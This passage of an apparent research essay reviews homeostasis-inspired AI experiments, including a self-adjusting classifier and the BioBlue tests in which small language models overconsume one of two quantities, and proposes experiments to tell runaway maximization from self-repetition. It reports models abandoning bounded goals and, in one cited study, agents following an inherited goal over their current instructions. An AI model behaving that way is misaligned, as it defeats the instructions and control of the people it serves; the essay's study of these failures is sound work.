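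The mechanism keeps the neurons' activity within limits, and the robot approaches the light only as a side effect. The result depends on evolution having selected robots in which the two went together, and nothing guarantees that they still will after an unfamiliar change. The connections could stop changing at a setting where every neuron is within its limits and the robot drives in circles. Hiroyuki Iizuka and Di Paolo returned to the problem in 2008 with work on strengthening the link between internal stability and behaviour. An AI agent with internal limits would face the same difficulty as the system that regulates its operator's approval.

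### A classifier that adjusts its own learning rate

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) criticised earlier designs, including Di Paolo's, on the grounds that a programmer had simply labelled some quantity "homeostatic". They wanted a network whose mistakes would affect its own ability to function. Their network sorted images into ten classes, such as the handwritten digits 0 to 9. Digits from 0 to 4 also lowered the network's learning rate (the size of the steps in gradient descent), and digits from 5 to 9 raised it.

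The network could accept or refuse each effect. The procedure, which ran once every 100 images, was as follows:

1. The network classifies the current image, say as a 7. A 7 would raise the learning rate by 0.0005, a tenth of its starting value of 0.005.
2. The program makes two copies of the network and trains each on the last 100 images, one at the higher rate and one at the current rate.
3. If the copy with the higher rate classifies those images more accurately, the network accepts the 7 and its rate goes up. Otherwise the rate stays the same.

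Man and colleagues changed the task during training by repeatedly picking two classes and swapping their labels, so that, for example, every 0 was labelled 9 and every 9 was labelled 0. They compared the self-adjusting network with one whose learning rate was constant and one whose rate varied at random, using 20 runs of each. With no swaps, the constant rate gave the best accuracy. Up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data, the self-adjusting network was only slightly worse. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network fell almost to chance, while the self-adjusting one raised its learning rate to suit the conditions and continued to improve. When a period of rapid swapping ended, however, it tended to keep the high rate, which made it less accurate afterwards.

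This shows that a network can usefully adjust how fast it learns, but it provides little evidence about networks with frozen weights. The network received the correct label after every image, including the new labels after each swap. Gradient descent used these labels to relearn, and the second loop affected only the speed of learning.

Man and colleagues' suggestion that the network's vulnerability produced the benefit is also doubtful. In their published pseudocode, the learning rate moves in the direction that the network's own label implies, even if the label is wrong. A network that mistakes a 2 for a 7 gets the effect of a 7, but only if a trial run has shown that this would help, so its errors can do it little direct harm. A simpler program could ignore the digits, try both a higher and a lower rate each time, and keep whichever worked better. It would have more options and might do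 at least as well. Man and colleagues did not test this or compare their method with Adam, a standard method for adjusting step size. A constant rate set higher from the start would also have been a useful comparison.

The procedure also differs from Ashby's. It has no limits or critical states, and it compares two settings before choosing one. It is therefore a short-sighted maximizer of accuracy that acts on an internal variable.

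### Language models with two levels to regulate

Neither experiment involved a language model. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could keep quantities near a target over many steps. The tests were entirely in text, so the models did not have to navigate a grid as in Pihlakas's other tests. At each step, the model received the current level of one or two quantities and replied with the amount of each to consume. The target for every level was 100, and small deviations from it were not penalized. Random changes of a few units pushed the levels up and down. Consuming a quantity raised its level, and the model could not lower a level, so if one was too high, the model had to consume none of that quantity and wait.

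The models were GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both small models from 2024, and each did ten trials of 100 steps. The February 2026 revision still used them. With one quantity, both models mostly kept the level close to its target. With two quantities, they often began well but then consumed far too much of one. The table shows part of a trial with GPT-4o mini.

| Step | Consumed of A | Consumed of B | A, relative to target | B, relative to target |
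|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 | +4 | −3 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | −2 | +5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −2 | +24 |
| 26 | 0 | 20 | −4 | +284 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 32 | 0 | 20 | +10 | +327 |
| 33 | 0 | 25 | +7 | +354 |
| 47 | 0 | 85 | +2 | +1,038 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | +3 | +10,978 |

By the end, B was more than a hundred times its target, but the model was regulating A correctly. A stayed within ten units of its target at every step that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print. At step 99 it was 6 units too low, and at step 100 the model consumed exactly 6 units of A.

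An ultrastable system would have started changing its configuration long before B reached 10,000. In these trials, a large deviation didn't make the models respond in a new way. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that once the models flip into such behaviour, they usually don't recover. The models corrected small deviations for a while, so they had something like the first of Ashby's feedbacks, but they showed no sign of the second.

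It is unclear how often this happens. Pihlakas and colleagues avoid averages because averaging would hide failures that begin at different steps and affect different quantities. That is a good reason to print individual runs, but they could still have counted the trials in which a level went, say, 50 units above its target. Some trials succeeded to the end, but the researchers selected only failures to print.

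### Maximization, repetition or weak competence

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the failures resemble those of runaway optimizers. One of their explanations is that the models fall back on maximizing when uncertain. The models might have learned this default from reinforcement learning, which generally treats more reward as better. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training may add up the rewards for different objectives, so a large gain on one can make up for neglect of another.

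The numbers fit this explanation poorly. The supply of B was unlimited, so a model maximizing B could have requested a million units at once. GPT-4o mini instead requested 15, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and was still adding 5 at a time near the end, when it requested 310, 315, 320 and 325. In another test, the same model had to harvest a crop that grew back. It settled into a cycle of harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units and kept to it even when the crop had reached its maximum of 20, where a maximizer would have harvested more.

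The design also complicates the interpretation, because consuming earned some reward in itself and the models were instructed to aim for the best rewards. A model that followed those instructions literally might consume more than the targets called for, even without a hidden tendency to maximize.

The models may instead have been copying their own earlier replies. The latest revision of *BioBlue* hypothesizes that they come to base their actions more on patterns in their recent replies than on the instructions. A language model learns by predicting how a text continues, and after fifty steps most of the text is a list of the model's own replies, so the natural continuation of 15, 20, 25 is 30. The same hypothesis would explain the cycle of 2, 3 and 4, and a trial in which Claude 3.5 Haiku consumed only 0 or 7 units of anything for many steps.

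*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports a similar result in more recent models. The researchers had agents trade stocks with a goal such as maximizing profit, but gave them a history in which the same agent had been pursuing the opposite, environmental goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B resisted drift better than older models in the ordinary version of the test, but with the conflicting history, both consistently failed to adopt the goal in their current instructions. The researchers could not tell whether the models had missed the new instructions or chosen to continue as before. In a related test, more explicit instructions helped some models but not others.

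Repetition is a better explanation of why a runaway continues than of why it starts. In one trial, GPT-4o mini had correctly consumed almost none of B for five steps, because B was more than 30 units too high. It then began consuming 5 units of B at nearly every step, though its preceding replies contained no such pattern to copy. The runaway may have started by chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they occasionally produce an odd reply, which the model may then copy. *BioBlue* also does not explain why runaways happen only with two quantities. The harvesting cycle shows that a model can get stuck repeating itself with one quantity, so the escalation, rather than the repetition, needs a special explanation.

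*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that, in agents doing long tasks, each step off the usual route to a solution made the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too. This is the opposite of Ashby's second feedback, in which a departure from the limits sets off a search for something better. The increase is fairly mild on its own. If an agent leaves the route 10 per cent of the time after a good step and is off it 32.7 per cent of the time after a bad one, it will be off the route in about 13 per cent of steps overall. The runaways in *BioBlue* are much more persistent.

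The simplest explanation is that two small, old models lacked the ability to follow an instruction reliably for a hundred steps. They clearly understood the task, since they handled one quantity well and in one trial kept both near their targets for about forty steps. But models have improved greatly at long tasks since 2024. *Capable but Unreliable* treats consistently taking the wrong path as the sign that a model lacks an ability. If the same model sometimes succeeds at the same task, chance lapses are a more likely cause of its failures. The mixed results in *BioBlue* suggest lapses, though a more capable model might have fewer of them or notice them sooner.

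Of the three explanations, the published runs best support repetition, probably triggered by an occasional lapse. *BioBlue* is therefore weak evidence that language models secretly maximize, and better evidence that a model may stop following a bounded goal written in its instructions.

### An experiment to tell them apart

The explanations imply different outcomes if an experimenter changes the history but not the levels. The experimenter could run a trial until the model has driven one level 50 units above its target, then continue it in several versions.

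| Change to the trial | If the model maximizes | If it repeats itself | If it lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all earlier steps, keeping the instructions and current levels | It soon consumes too much again | It stops consuming too much | It makes as many errors as at the start of a new trial |
| Swap the order of A and B in the reply | It keeps raising the same quantity | It keeps the large number in the same place, so the other quantity rises | It makes errors with both |
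| Add an option to consume 1,000 units at once | It takes the option | It continues the old series of numbers | It takes the option occasionally, by mistake |

Deleting the history would be fair to the model, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the task doesn't strictly require it. The swap needs more care, because a model that missed the announcement would seem to be repeating itself. The experimenter could check for this by asking the model which number now stands for which quantity.

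No version of the test should reward consumption itself, and the test should include current models. It also needs many more trials, because if a model showed runaway behaviour in one trial out of ten, a set of ten trials would miss it about 35 per cent of the time.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes a similar instrument and argues that drift is at least two different failures. In one, called binding drift, mistakes about what the agent is observing build up into a coherent but false picture of its surroundings. Each failure has its own repair, and the researchers can switch off one repair at a time to measure its effect. The instrument also rejects runs in which the machinery itself has malfunctioned. *BioBlue* would benefit from separating failures in the same way, because a model that misreads the level of B needs a different remedy from one that reads it correctly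 but still overshoots.

The experimenter could also add the feedback that the models seem to lack. A program would monitor both levels and register a critical state whenever the model consumed more of a quantity already 20 units above its target. It would then delete the history and replace the instructions with another wording, picked at random from a list, and it would keep the first wording that led to no further critical states. If the model had only been repeating itself, deleting the history should end the runaway whatever the new wording was. If it had a lasting tendency to maximize, the runaway would keep returning until the program found a wording that suppressed the tendency, and the list might not contain one.
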